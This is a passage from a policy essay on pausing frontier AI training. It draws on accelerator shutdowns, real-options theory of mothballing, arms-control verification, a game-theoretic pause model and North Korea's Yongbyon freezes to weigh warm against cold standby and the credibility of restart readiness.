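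The Tevatron, at Fermilab near Chicago, was the world's most powerful collider until the LHC overtook it. Physicists asked to run it for three more years, at an extra cost of about $35 million a year, but the Department of Energy said in January 2011 that it could not find the money. Fermilab switched the Tevatron off that September.

Fermilab left much of the Tevatron's ring in its tunnel, but the accelerator also needed antiprotons, which other machines on the site made and stored. Fermilab converted those machines to produce beams for experiments on muons and neutrinos, two other kinds of particle. This put the machines to good use but made a restart impractical within a few years, even though the accelerator in the tunnel still looked largely complete. Anyone judging how quickly a stopped AI project could restart would likewise have to consider its sources of power, data and staff as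 well as its main data centre.

Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State took a third course by replacing its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which finished its last run in February 2026, with the Electron-Ion Collider. The new collider will use RHIC's tunnel, the machines that feed it and much of one of its two magnet rings, along with a new ring for electrons. Brookhaven expects to start it up in the 2030s. Many of RHIC's staff can move to the new project, where their knowledge of the old magnets will be useful for decades.

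### Are planned shutdowns a good model for an AI halt?

During its shutdowns, the LHC had paid work for its crew, a target restart date, and a laboratory that protected the supporting machines because it would need them again. PEP-II had none of these, and it deteriorated as a working system mainly because SLAC had better uses for the resources around it. A halted AI project would probably keep more of its ability if its staff were funded to work on the same systems, such as by testing existing models and improving security, and if someone were responsible for keeping the supporting equipment together.

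The comparison exaggerates the benefit of planning, however. CERN schedules the LHC's return because physicists still want to use it, whereas PEP-II had completed most of its research programme and the Tevatron had a stronger competitor, so a firm date would not have made either worth restarting.

CERN's funding is also unusually secure. Its 25 member states share the cost, and it can plan a shutdown years ahead. The American machines depended on annual budgets, and a single cut ended PEP-II's last run five months early. An AI company would have to pay its idle training staff from sales of existing models or from investors' money, and investors might not wait four years.

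Governments also can't easily set dates for an AI halt as CERN does for its shutdowns. CERN knows which magnets it has to replace and roughly how long that takes. If an AI halt is to last until developers can control more capable models, nobody can say in advance when it will end. Governments could still set dates for reviewing the evidence, which would give staff something to work towards, but they could not promise that a review would lead to a restart.

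The biggest difference between pausing an accelerator and pausing frontier AI is what a competitor can gain. No other laboratory has a machine that could take the LHC's place before 2030, and if one did, CERN would lose some discoveries and prestige. When the LHC overtook the Tevatron, many American physicists were already working on the LHC's experiments, and others joined them. A country that stopped training AI and was overtaken by a rival could not count on the rival sharing its results.

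## When is it worth paying to stay ready?

Spending to keep idle facilities ready has ranged from almost nothing at Palisades in the spring of 2022 to about ¥1.2 trillion a year for Japan's reactors. Economists study such choices with real-options theory, which treats a stopped facility as an option because its owner has the right to restart it but does not have to. The holding cost is what the owner pays to keep that right.

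### A copper mine that can close and reopen

Brennan and Schwartz (1985), in *Evaluating Natural Resource Investments*, worked out when the owner of a copper mine should close or reopen it as the price of copper moves unpredictably. In this model, as Cortazar, Gravet and Urzua describe it in *The Valuation of Multidimensional American Real Options using Computer-based Simulation*, the owner pays once to close the mine, once to reopen it, and every year in between for maintenance. Without maintenance, a closed mine could cave in or flood, as Pindyck (1990) explains in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*. The owner can also abandon the mine, which ends the maintenance cost but gives up the option to reopen it.

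The best policy depends on three trigger prices. The owner should reopen a closed mine when copper rises above the highest trigger, close an open mine when copper falls below the middle one, and abandon a closed mine if copper falls below the lowest. Between the top two triggers, the owner should leave the mine as it is.

The mine values in this table come from the 1985 article, as Cortazar and colleagues reprint them. The last column is calculated from the difference between the two values.

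| Copper price per pound | Value if open | Value if closed | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | $4.15 million | $4.35 million | Close the mine if it is open |
| $0.50 | $7.95 million | $8.11 million | Leave it as it is |
| $0.60 | $12.52 million | $12.49 million | Leave it as it is |
| $0.70 | $17.56 million | $17.38 million | Leave it as it is |
| $0.80 | $22.88 million | $22.68 million | Reopen the mine if it is closed |

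The gap between the mine's value open and its value closed never exceeds $200,000, because switching in either direction costs that much. At 50 cents, an open mine would be worth $160,000 more closed, but closing it would cost $200,000. At 70 cents, a closed mine would be worth $180,000 more open, but the owner should still leave it shut because opening it would also cost $200,000.

### Why uncertainty slows both decisions

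Switching costs alone would make an owner hesitate, and uncertainty makes the owner hesitate more. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a firm that must pay a fixed sum to enter a market and another to leave it. If the firm expected the current price to last, it should enter once that price covered its running costs plus interest on the entry cost, and leave once the price fell below its running costs by more than the interest on the exit cost. When prices move unpredictably, the firm should wait for a higher price before entering and accept a lower one before leaving.

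Pindyck illustrates the value of waiting with a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will settle permanently at $150 or $50, with equal chances. At 10% interest, building now brings an expected profit of $300 in today's money. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises brings an expected $386. The owner who waits gives up a year of sales but avoids building a factory whose widgets sell for only $50.

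Stopping works in much the same way. An owner who closes at the first loss may soon have to pay to reopen, so running at a loss for a while can be sensible. Economists call this hysteresis, an effect that outlasts its cause. Pindyck uses it to explain why many copper mines built in the 1970s, when prices were high, stayed open in the mid-1980s, when real prices were at their lowest since the Great Depression.

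The effect can be large. In another of Pindyck's examples, a plant costs $100 to build and $10 a year to run, and its owner can stop and restart it for free. The owner should build once the price of the plant's product reaches $14 if that price is certain, but should wait until it reaches $23.80 if it varies by about 20% a year.

Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that real firms wait for high prices before investing and absorb long periods of losses before leaving. Micron's years of losses at Lehi and the 17 years before the Tennessee Valley Authority decided to restart Browns Ferry Unit 1 fit the theory, but they would also fit ordinary indecision. Pindyck himself warned in 1990 that the research was largely theoretical and that nobody knew how large the effects were in practice.

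Waiting can also be a mistake. Pindyck notes that a firm may have to invest quickly to get ahead of a competitor, and that the more a delay costs, the weaker the case for waiting. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, found that a firm may quickly abandon research with unpredictable outcomes as its prospects decline, sometimes while it still expects a profit. Since frontier training is partly research, an AI developer might be quicker to stop than a mine owner.

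A cheap restart may make developers more willing to pause voluntarily. When it costs less to close and reopen a mine, the triggers for doing so move closer together, and owners close sooner. Similarly, a developer unsure whether its next model is dangerous would need less evidence to justify pausing, and less to justify resuming, if restarting were cheap.

### Mothballing as a third choice

Dixit and Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) extended the theory to a firm that can run its facility, mothball it or scrap it. The extended theory accounts for the one-off costs of building, mothballing, restarting and scrapping the facility. Economists still use it. For example, an appendix to *Dynamic Switching Models for Truck-only Delivery and Drone-assisted Truck Delivery* (2025) adapts it to delivery companies that can switch between types of fleet.

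Mothballing a facility is worthwhile only if maintaining it costs little enough and restarting it saves enough compared with building a new one. Otherwise the owner should keep running it through bad times and then scrap it, which is close to what chip makers do.

### A rule for choosing between warm and cold standby

Unlike a mine owner, who can reopen when prices are high enough, a developer halted by a treaty has to wait for other people to end the halt and does not know when they will. It can still choose between warm and cold standby, and a simple rule can help it compare the two.

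Suppose the halt has the same chance of ending each year, however long it has already lasted. Call the yearly rate λ (the Greek letter lambda). If λ is 0.1, the halt has roughly a 10% chance of ending each year, and the average halt lasts 1/λ, or ten years. For each kind of standby, let *m* be the yearly holding cost (written *h* in the earlier formula), *R* the restart cost and *d* the restart time in years. Let *D* be what the developer loses for each year that the restart takes, for example in sales. The expected total cost of either kind of standby is then:

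*m*/λ + *R* + *D* × *d*

Comparing the two totals and multiplying by λ gives the rule. Warm standby is cheaper when:

m_warm − m_cold < λ[(R_cold − R_warm) + D(d_cold − d_warm)]

The left side is the extra yearly cost of warm standby, and the right side is the yearly chance that the halt ends, multiplied by what warm standby would save if it did. Warm standby therefore works like insurance: you pay a premium every year and get a payout when the halt ends. Interest does not change the answer, because it reduces the value of the expected premiums and the expected payout in the same proportion.

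These invented numbers show how the rule works:

| | Warm standby | Cold standby |
|---|---|---|
| Holding cost per year (*m*) | $100 million | $20 million |
| Restart cost (*R*) | $50 million | $450 million |
| Restart time (*d*) | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| Loss per year of delay (*D*) | $200 million | $200 million |

Warm standby costs an extra $80 million a year. When the halt ends, it saves $800 million, half in restart costs and half by avoiding a two-year delay. It is worth paying for if the yearly rate at which the halt ends is above 0.1, which means the developer expects the halt to last less than ten years on average.

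| Average length of halt | Expected cost of warm standby | Expected cost of cold standby |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $650 million | $1,050 million |
| 10 years | $1,150 million | $1,150 million |
| 20 years | $2,150 million | $1,350 million |

Misjudging the length of the halt can therefore be expensive. A developer that chooses warm standby because it expects a five-year halt will overspend by $800 million if the average halt is actually 20 years.

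### What a race does to the answer

*D* is probably the least certain number here. If delay cost nothing, warm standby would save only the $400 million in restart costs, and the break-even halt would be five years. Every $40 million added to *D* lengthens the break-even halt by a year. At $1 billion per year of delay, warm standby is cheaper if the average halt is shorter than 30 years. At $5 billion, the break-even point is 130 years, and hardly any plausible halt would be long enough to justify cold standby.

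*D* could easily be this large for a frontier developer whose competitors are only months behind. It may also differ from one year of delay to the next. A developer that returns three months after its competitors might lose a few customers, while one that returns two years after them might lose its place in the market.

Much of that loss would be a competitor's gain. Suppose *D* is $1 billion for each developer, but $800 million of it is business that moves to whoever restarts first. Only the other $200 million is lost to the industry. If the halt is likely to last 20 years, each developer would choose warm standby on its own, because 20 years is below its break-even point of 30. But if all of them choose warm standby, nobody gains a lead, and each spends $800 million more than if they had all chosen cold. They would save money by agreeing to use cold standby, provided each could check that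 the others had done so.

### Halts that get more expensive or never end

The calculation so far assumes that the restart cost stays the same however long the project is idle. Suppose instead that decay adds $20 million to the cost of restarting from cold standby for every idle year. Leaving interest aside, this is the same as raising the cold holding cost from $20 million to $40 million a year. Holding the project in warm standby then costs $60 million a year more than cold, and the break-even length of a halt rises from 10 years to a little over 13. If decay added $80 million or more a year, warm standby would always be cheaper.

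In practice, restart costs can also rise suddenly, for example when a closed power station loses its right to use the grid. Where that is the risk, it is better to pay to keep that right than to put the whole station in warm standby.

Restart time can also grow because an owner may not begin as soon as the halt ends. Pindyck describes a model he built with Saman Majd in which a firm can pause construction partway through. The longer a project takes to build, the more valuable it must look before the firm should continue, since more can change before it is finished. *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags* (Sødal, 2001) also includes delays in the theory of entry and exit. A developer in cold standby might wait to see whether permission to train will last before committing $450 million. If it waited a year, the break-even halt in the example would rise to 12.5 years.

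Some halts may never end. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a halt is permanent and an 80% chance that it will end at a rate of 0.25 per year. The average length is then infinite, so a rule based on average length no longer works, but a rule based on the yearly rate still does. At first the effective rate is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2, so the developer should choose warm standby.

The longer the halt lasts, the more likely it is to be permanent. After about seven years, the chance that it will ever end has fallen to 40%, and the effective rate has fallen to 0.1. If the halt is still in force then, the developer should move to cold standby, assuming the move itself costs little.

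The same reasoning shows when to give up. If a project restarted from cold standby would be worth $1 billion after restart costs, the $20 million holding cost is worth paying as long as the effective rate is above 0.02, which it is for about 15 years. On these numbers, the developer should spend seven years in warm standby and eight in cold, then close the project.

### Owners who may stop paying

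The rule also depends on the owner paying for as long as the halt lasts. SLAC's PEP-II ring lost its funding in a single budget cut, and an AI company's investors could stop paying just as suddenly.

Suppose the halt has a yearly rate of ending of 0.2, so that it lasts five years on average and warm standby is $400 million cheaper than cold. If the money for warm standby runs out at the same yearly rate, it has a 50% chance of running out before the halt ends, and the expected saving falls to $200 million. Warm standby is still the better choice if the remaining staff can move the project into proper cold standby. But if they leave in a hurry and the neglect adds more than $400 million to the restart cost, cold standby would have been the better choice from the start.

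The owner could set the money aside in advance, but this would be expensive. A halt expected to last five years still has about a 5% chance of lasting more than 15. Covering 15 years of warm standby would take a fund of $1.5 billion, before counting any interest it earned, which is three times the expected holding cost.

Governments could pay instead, but developers would have to believe that the payments would continue and that they would eventually be allowed to restart. Pindyck argues that stable and credible policy may encourage investment more than tax incentives do. A developer that doubts it will ever be allowed to resume has little reason to keep its training staff, even with a generous subsidy.

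### A calculation without a rival

All these calculations take λ and *D* as given and assume that nobody reacts to the developer's decision to stay ready. But a rival who sees trained staff and working AI chips might stay ready too, or restart first, which could end the halt sooner. A short restart time is what would worry a rival most, but the rule includes only the money it saves.

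## Why can readiness to restart make a halt hard to believe?

Even if two countries are sincere when they agree to halt frontier training, neither can promise what its government will want in three years, after an election, a war scare or a discovery that makes training look more valuable. If one could resume training within two weeks, the other has to plan for that. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from a lasting agreement, but at least one cannot show that it will still want to keep it.

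The invented costs used earlier show how readiness makes the problem worse. Restarting cost $50 million from warm standby and $450 million from cold. A developer that expected to gain $300 million by restarting early, and expected no punishment, would net $250 million from warm standby but lose $150 million from cold. If the developer were in cold standby, a rival who knew these figures could rely on its promise not to restart early, even if the rival thought it was thoroughly dishonest.

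But a high restart cost deters a developer only when the gain from restarting is smaller than that cost. If a lead in AI were worth $5 billion, the developer would restart from either state, and the rival would care mostly about how long restarting would take.

### Why "stopped" is not a full answer

In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, the economist and nuclear strategist Schelling (2009) asked what it means for a country to "have" the bomb. He compared this to asking whether Switzerland has an army, and answered that it doesn't really, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. He therefore thought the useful answer about nuclear weapons was a schedule of how many a government could build, and how soon. The United States needed about five years to build its first two. Schelling thought India, which already knew how, might need a few weeks or less, depending on how ready it kept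 its people and supplies.

He expected countries to be nervous in a world without nuclear weapons. The former nuclear powers would keep plans to rebuild their weapons at short notice and to attack each other's facilities. In a crisis, each would fear that another had already begun rebuilding, and whoever finished first could threaten or attack the rest.

Preparations can also be hard to tell apart from the act itself. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) reproduces a passage from Schelling's book *Arms and Influence* about how European countries prepared for war in 1914. They called up reserves and moved them by rail, which a country would also do to start a war. A halted AI project in warm standby could cause a milder form of this confusion. Its crews would regularly power up AI chips and run test jobs, and a rival monitoring its electricity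 use might not be able to tell maintenance from the start of a breakout.

### What a rival can learn from a holding cost

A party can do something costly to make others believe it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a leader to do this. Sinking costs means spending money now, for example to mobilise troops. Tying hands means creating a penalty that the leader will suffer only if they don't follow through, such as the anger of voters who heard the promise.

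A holding cost is a sunk cost in this sense, because the owner pays it every year whether or not it ever restarts. But paying it is a poor way to make a halt convincing. Mobilising troops prepares a state to fight, which is what it wants its rival to expect. A halted developer wants its rival to believe that it will not train, but the holding cost pays for its ability to train.

Spending on standby also changes what the owner would gain from restarting. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, made a similar point about troops. A state pays for mobilisation whether or not it fights, but mobilisation also makes it more likely to win a war, which gives it more reason to fight. In his model, unlike models with only one of these effects, a state can sometimes bluff. By analogy, a rival should be careful about inferring a fixed intention from spending on standby.

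Dismantling mainly ties the owner's hands, because restarting will take more money and time whatever the owner later wants. It also sinks a cost, the value of the equipment. Its effect is similar to that of the political punishment Fearon had in mind, but it works by physical means.

| Action | Cost now | Effect on a later restart | What a rival can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping training | Lost progress | None by itself | The owner cares enough about the halt to give something up |
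| Paying for warm standby | The holding cost | Cheaper and faster | The owner values being able to return |
| Making a public promise | Little | A political penalty, if voters or investors care | Depends on how likely they are to punish a breach |
| Dismantling | The value of the equipment | Dearer and slower | The owner cannot return quickly, even if it changes its mind |

The progress a developer loses during a pause is evidence that the pause is sincere, but only for the time already lost. When Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, it gave up valuable progress in a close race, but a competitor could infer little from that about whether Anthropic would wait a seventh week.

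Even dismantling persuades a rival only if nothing important can be hidden. Schelling remarked that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator. A developer could scrap its AI chips in front of inspectors and still be unable to prove that it had kept no copy of a checkpoint.

### The timely-warning test

Nuclear safeguards offer a more practical approach, which does not require judging intentions. Governments have had to apply something like it to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon and Iran's enrichment programme.

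The test comes from a 1978 US law, now in the U.S. Code under *Subsequent arrangements*. It covers the reprocessing of nuclear fuel that another country got from the United States or irradiated in an American-supplied reactor. Reprocessing extracts plutonium, which the country could use in a bomb. In certain cases, officials may approve reprocessing only if they judge that it will not significantly raise the risk of proliferation. They must give the most weight to whether the United States would have "timely warning" of any diversion "well in advance" of when the country could turn the material into a bomb.

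International inspectors work to a less demanding standard. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims for timely detection, which means discovering a diversion within the time needed to convert the material for a bomb (Greenberg, 2019, *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*). An alarm on the last day of that period would meet this standard but leave no time to act.

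Applied to a halt, the timely-warning test is:

restart time > detection time + response time

Detection time runs from the start of the breakout until the other side learns of it. Response time runs from then until the other side's response takes effect.

Suppose inspectors need two months to discover a secret restart, and governments need another four to agree on sanctions and make them effective, a total of six months. If the cheating developer needs two weeks to restart, it will have been training for five and a half months before the sanctions take effect. If it needs a year, the sanctions will take effect six months before it can begin training. A halt with a two-week restart could still pass the test, but only if detection and response together took less than 14 days. That would probably require monitoring equipment that raises an alarm almost at once and a response that governments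 had agreed in advance.

A restart that takes a year is not automatically safe either. Suppose the first eight months consist of hiring engineers and ordering parts, which inspectors cannot tell from ordinary business. If inspectors need two months to detect the breakout once visible work starts, they find it in month 10. Sanctions take effect four months later, in month 14, which is two months too late. The test also depends on how much capacity a cheater needs, because some of it may return long before the rest, as at the Naka chip factory. If a tenth of a developer's compute were enough to do something dangerous, the test should use the time needed to restore that tenth.

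The IAEA's own targets show how hard the test is to pass. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) compared the agency's estimates of conversion time with its detection goals.

| Material | Time to convert it into bomb components | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
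| The same materials in used fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In every row, the detection goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time. For metal it is about three times as long, and teaching slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) still describe timely detection in that case as "not possible". The conversion times look realistic. Cochran calculated that in 1945 Los Alamos must have made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He thought that even a month was too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or for inspectors to report through the IAEA's board to the UN Security Council.

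In the IAEA's defence, these are worst-case estimates. They assume the state has already built its secret facilities, tested its methods and made the rest of the bomb. They also leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. But inspections were less frequent than the goals required, because the agency was short of money and some member states resisted.

The result of the test can also change over time. From the 1980s, the US government gave several partners advance consent, lasting about 30 years, to reprocess fuel. Greenberg argues that this made little sense under a timely-warning standard, because officials can't know how quickly a country could build a bomb decades later. A congressional watchdog had reached much the same conclusion in 1988. A government relying on an AI halt would have to repeat the test as chips and training methods improved.

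### Why readiness can make a halt safer

A strong counterargument is that a country able to restart quickly can also respond quickly to cheating, so a rival has less to gain by cheating.

Arms controllers have long thought this way. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, described a new approach to arms control that accepted that the ability to retaliate should be improved, because it deterred attack. Half a century later, though he worried about a disarmed world, Schelling suggested that former nuclear powers might deter each other by making it known that they would promptly match any rearmament.

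On this argument, a developer considering breaking out of an AI halt has to ask how long its lead would last. If its rival would be training again two weeks after finding out, the lead might last a couple of months, and the halt that protected both of them would be over. So short a lead might not be worth losing that protection.

Readiness also makes it less risky to join a halt. A government that had to dismantle its AI projects could fall years behind if one rival cheated successfully. The Palisades reactor has taken more than three and a half years to come back, even with a willing regulator and generous subsidies, and few governments would accept such a delay in a race they thought mattered. If they can keep their projects ready, they lose much less by trusting the wrong partner, so more of them might sign.

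A country that could restart on its own would also have a response that didn't require persuading anyone else. Sanctions need allies, who have their own interests.

On this view, paying to stay ready to restart is a useful signal after all, because it makes the threat "we will restart if you do" more believable. It also makes the promise "we will not restart first" less believable.

If people wanted the halt because training was dangerous, however, a country that answers cheating by restarting adds to the danger. It may prefer to stay stopped and accept second place, and a rival who guesses this will not be deterred from cheating. False alarms are another problem. When a rival can restart in two weeks, a government that receives a worrying report has little time to check it before deciding whether to restart too.

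### When only one side is ready

If the response to cheating is to restart, the responder's own restart time becomes part of its response time. Two equally ready sides can then never pass the timely-warning test, however fast or slow they are, because the cheater always begins first. A better question is how large a head start the cheater gets:

head start = detection time + decision time + responder's restart time − cheater's restart time

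Suppose detection takes two months, as before, and the responder takes one more month to decide to restart.

| Cheater's restart time | Responder's restart time | Cheater resumes training | Responder resumes training | Cheater's head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Two weeks | Month 0.5 | Month 3.5 | 3 months |
| One year | One year | Month 12 | Month 15 | 3 months |
| Two weeks | One year | Month 0.5 | Month 15 | 14.5 months |
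| One year | Two weeks | Month 12 | Month 3.5 | None, as the responder resumes 8.5 months earlier |

When both sides are equally ready to restart, a cheater gets the same three-month head start whether restarting takes two weeks or a year. But a slower restart gives the other side more time to respond before training begins. If restarting takes two weeks, the cheater has already been training for six weeks before anyone notices. If it takes a year, the other side notices ten months before training begins and has time to check the evidence, negotiate or impose sanctions.

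Unequal readiness is much more dangerous than equal readiness. A country that needs a year to restart would take a serious risk by joining a halt with one that needs two weeks. The faster country would be quite safe and might not understand the other's concern. The slower country could reasonably ask the faster one to remove parts until their restart times matched, or ask for permission to shorten its own.

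Whether readiness deters cheating therefore depends on how long a lead has to be before it is decisive. If a developer needs to be a year ahead, a three-month head start gains it little, and two ready sides can deter each other. If three months is enough, readiness on both sides does not deter cheating, and both would be safer with slow restarts that gave them time to respond in other ways. Nuclear weapons are close to the second case, because a country could use its first few to stop its rival building any. Nobody knows how long a lead in AI would have to be, though people who expect AI to speed up its own development tend to think a fairly short one could be enough.

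### Gan's model of a pause with a rival

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an unrefereed working paper from November 2026, Texas A&M economist Li Gan tries to put numbers on these questions. The paper tests what would have to be true for an agreement such as AI 2040: Plan A, a proposed US–Chinese pause, to hold.

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast when the gap is wide and slows down as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops and the follower carries on, the follower therefore needs longer than six months to draw level. With a steady pace of research, its catch-up time is:

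(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Here *G* is the gap in capability, δ (delta) is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as compute grows and models improve, and the catch-up time at the start of a pause is 12 months.

Now suppose both sides stop training but keep installing AI chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. After two years of compliance, neither side's best model has improved, so the gap between them is the same. But if the follower starts cheating at that point, it has 16 times as much compute as it did at the start and can do its own research four times as fast. The chips it installed without breaking any rule have cut its catch-up time to 5.74 months.

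If the follower cheats, the leader's window to respond is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. The main example sets the leader's restart time to zero, so the window equals the catch-up time. If the leader cheats, Gan simply assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if its rival doesn't find out in time, and loses 1.5 if the rival does, because the rival then restarts and the race resumes. With those payoffs, a 32% chance of being caught within the window is enough to deter cheating.

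That chance depends on the length of the window as well as the quality of the monitoring. If monitors would make *q* findings a month on average, the chance of at least one during a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*qw*). To reach 32%, *qw* has to be about 0.383. If the window halves, the countries need monitoring that produces findings at twice the rate.

Each party gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, but monitoring reduces that gain by 27 × *q*. They will accept monitoring only if it doesn't cancel the gain, so *q* cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by that limit gives 6.89 months as the shortest window in which an agreement can work.

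| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring to each country | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No, because it exceeds the gain of 1.5 |

Catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on at least one country would rather race than pay for monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up before it ends. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation fails from the start.

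Even where a halt can hold, it is always possible that both countries will race instead, because each will cheat if it expects the other to. With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a follower that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of getting away with it.

### Which assumptions decide the result

Gan says the inputs are illustrative. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes AI forecasts and scenarios. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs, and notes that there is no evidence to show how much countries value survival and control.

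In the next table, the figure for a more valuable breakout comes from applying Gan's formula to a new payoff. The others are Gan's own results.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| AI progress takes twice as long at full speed | 19.1 |
| Both countries do equal safety research during the pause | 25.5 |
| The follower's time to answer a breakout by the leader also shrinks as compute grows, instead of staying at 12 months | 12.4 |
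| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Successful cheating is worth 3.5 instead of 3.2 | About 10 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

Small changes in the assumptions move the date a lot. Raising the payoff from successful cheating by less than 10% shortens the agreement by almost nine months. Nobody could measure that payoff to within 10%, so the 18.9-month figure should not guide a treaty.

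The shrinking of the window is more robust, appearing in every variation Gan tries that has a window at all. But it depends on compute growing during the pause. If both countries stopped adding chips, and nothing else made research faster, a cheater in month 24 would need as long as a cheater in month 1, so the window would stop shrinking. Gan treats the growth of compute as fixed, but companies might well buy fewer chips if they could not train on them.

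The model's result also depends on counting a breakout as a success as soon as the follower passes the leader's halted AI. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out all 36 months, the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower would have nobody to learn from, and its own research is much slower. If only reaching that level first mattered, this follower would have no reason to cheat. How soon it could pass the leader matters if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military crisis.

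The leader's threat to restart may also not be believable. Gan's payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the scenario used for the rest of the model puts it at 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather stay halted than join the race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation can then hold until month 10.4. This weakens the case for readiness as a deterrent, because the people most worried about AI have the least believable threat to resume building it.

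Gan's cheater also starts at full speed on the first day, as if it had been in perfect warm standby. If both countries needed six months to restart, their delays would cancel out, but the cheater's compute would keep growing while it prepared. Cooperation could then hold until about month 12.9, six months earlier than in the main example. If only the leader needed six months, its window at the start would be six months, less than the 6.89 months it needs, and no agreement could begin. If only the follower needed six months, the window in month 24 would be about ten and a half months instead of 5.74.

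So in this model, as in the simpler table of head starts, the difference between the two sides' restart times matters more than the length of the restarts. The calculation probably understates the benefit of slow restarts a little, because it assumes that inspectors are no more likely to notice six months of rehiring, repairs and testing than a training run on machines that were already switched on.

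## What happened when nuclear programmes were halted but could be restarted?

The restart times in Gan's model are assumptions, but North Korea and Iran have restarted halted nuclear programmes while their rivals watched. The United States, by contrast, spent more than 30 years ready to resume nuclear tests without carrying one out.

### North Korea's first freeze

North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon has a small reactor that can make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. A nearby plant makes the reactor's fuel rods, and a reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from the used rods. In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze all three and to stop building two much larger reactors. In return, the United States promised fuel oil and help in obtaining modern power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site to monitor the freeze.

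North Korea dismantled nothing. It also kept about 8,000 used fuel rods, sealed in cans, with the plutonium still inside them.

In October 2002 the United States said North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and fuel oil shipments stopped soon afterward. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, North Korea told the agency on 12 December that it was lifting the freeze. The country began cutting seals and disabling cameras on 22 December, or 21 December according to the IAEA (2002), and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December.

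North Korea restarted the reactor within weeks, after it had been idle for more than eight years. The US Congressional Research Service (2004) dates the restart to January 2003, while Arms Control Today (2004) dates it to February. Palisades has taken almost four years, but it is a far larger reactor and has to satisfy a regulator.

Other governments had immediate warning, because North Korea announced its decision and inspectors were on site. But the UN Security Council did not respond until 9 April 2003, when it expressed "concern". The freeze failed the timely-warning test because of this slow response.

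After the inspectors left, reprocessing was much harder to track than the reactor. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Nikitin, 2012) explains that satellites correctly showed the reactor starting up. They also showed trucks at Yongbyon in January and activity at the reprocessing plant in April, but analysts could not tell whether the used fuel had been moved. North Korea claimed to have processed all of it by June. South Korea's defence ministry later estimated that the North made 30 kilograms of plutonium in about three years. The restarted reactor could have made only about 18 kilograms in that time, so much of the rest probably came from the stored fuel.

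The freeze still had lasting effects, although nobody had designed it to be irreversible. At 6 kilograms a year, the small reactor could have produced up to 48 kilograms of plutonium in the eight years it was shut down. The two larger reactors never recovered. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited Yongbyon several times and judged in *Report of Visit to the Democratic People's Republic of North Korea (DPRK)* (2008) that the larger reactors could not be salvaged and that North Korea would have to start them again from scratch. Part of the fuel plant also deteriorated so badly during the freeze that North Korea abandoned the building.

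### Measuring disablement in months

North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, and in February 2007 it agreed with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea to stop again. It shut down Yongbyon that July. Hecker's slides from that year, published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describe the plants as on monitored standby and "readily reversible".

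Arms Control Today (2007) reported that American officials did not want a repeat of 2002, when North Korea had been able to restart the reactor in little more than a month. They therefore wanted North Korea to remove or damage parts as well as shut the reactor down, so that a restart would take longer. A US statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute (2007) said only that reversing this disablement should take "significant time and effort", but officials told reporters they were aiming for 12 months.

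The Americans counted 11 steps and the North Koreans 12. The table groups the steps by job and gives experts' estimates of how long each job would take to undo.

| Disablement step | Progress by April 2009 | Estimated time to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Removing machinery and cutting steam lines at the reprocessing plant | Finished | About 6–8 weeks |
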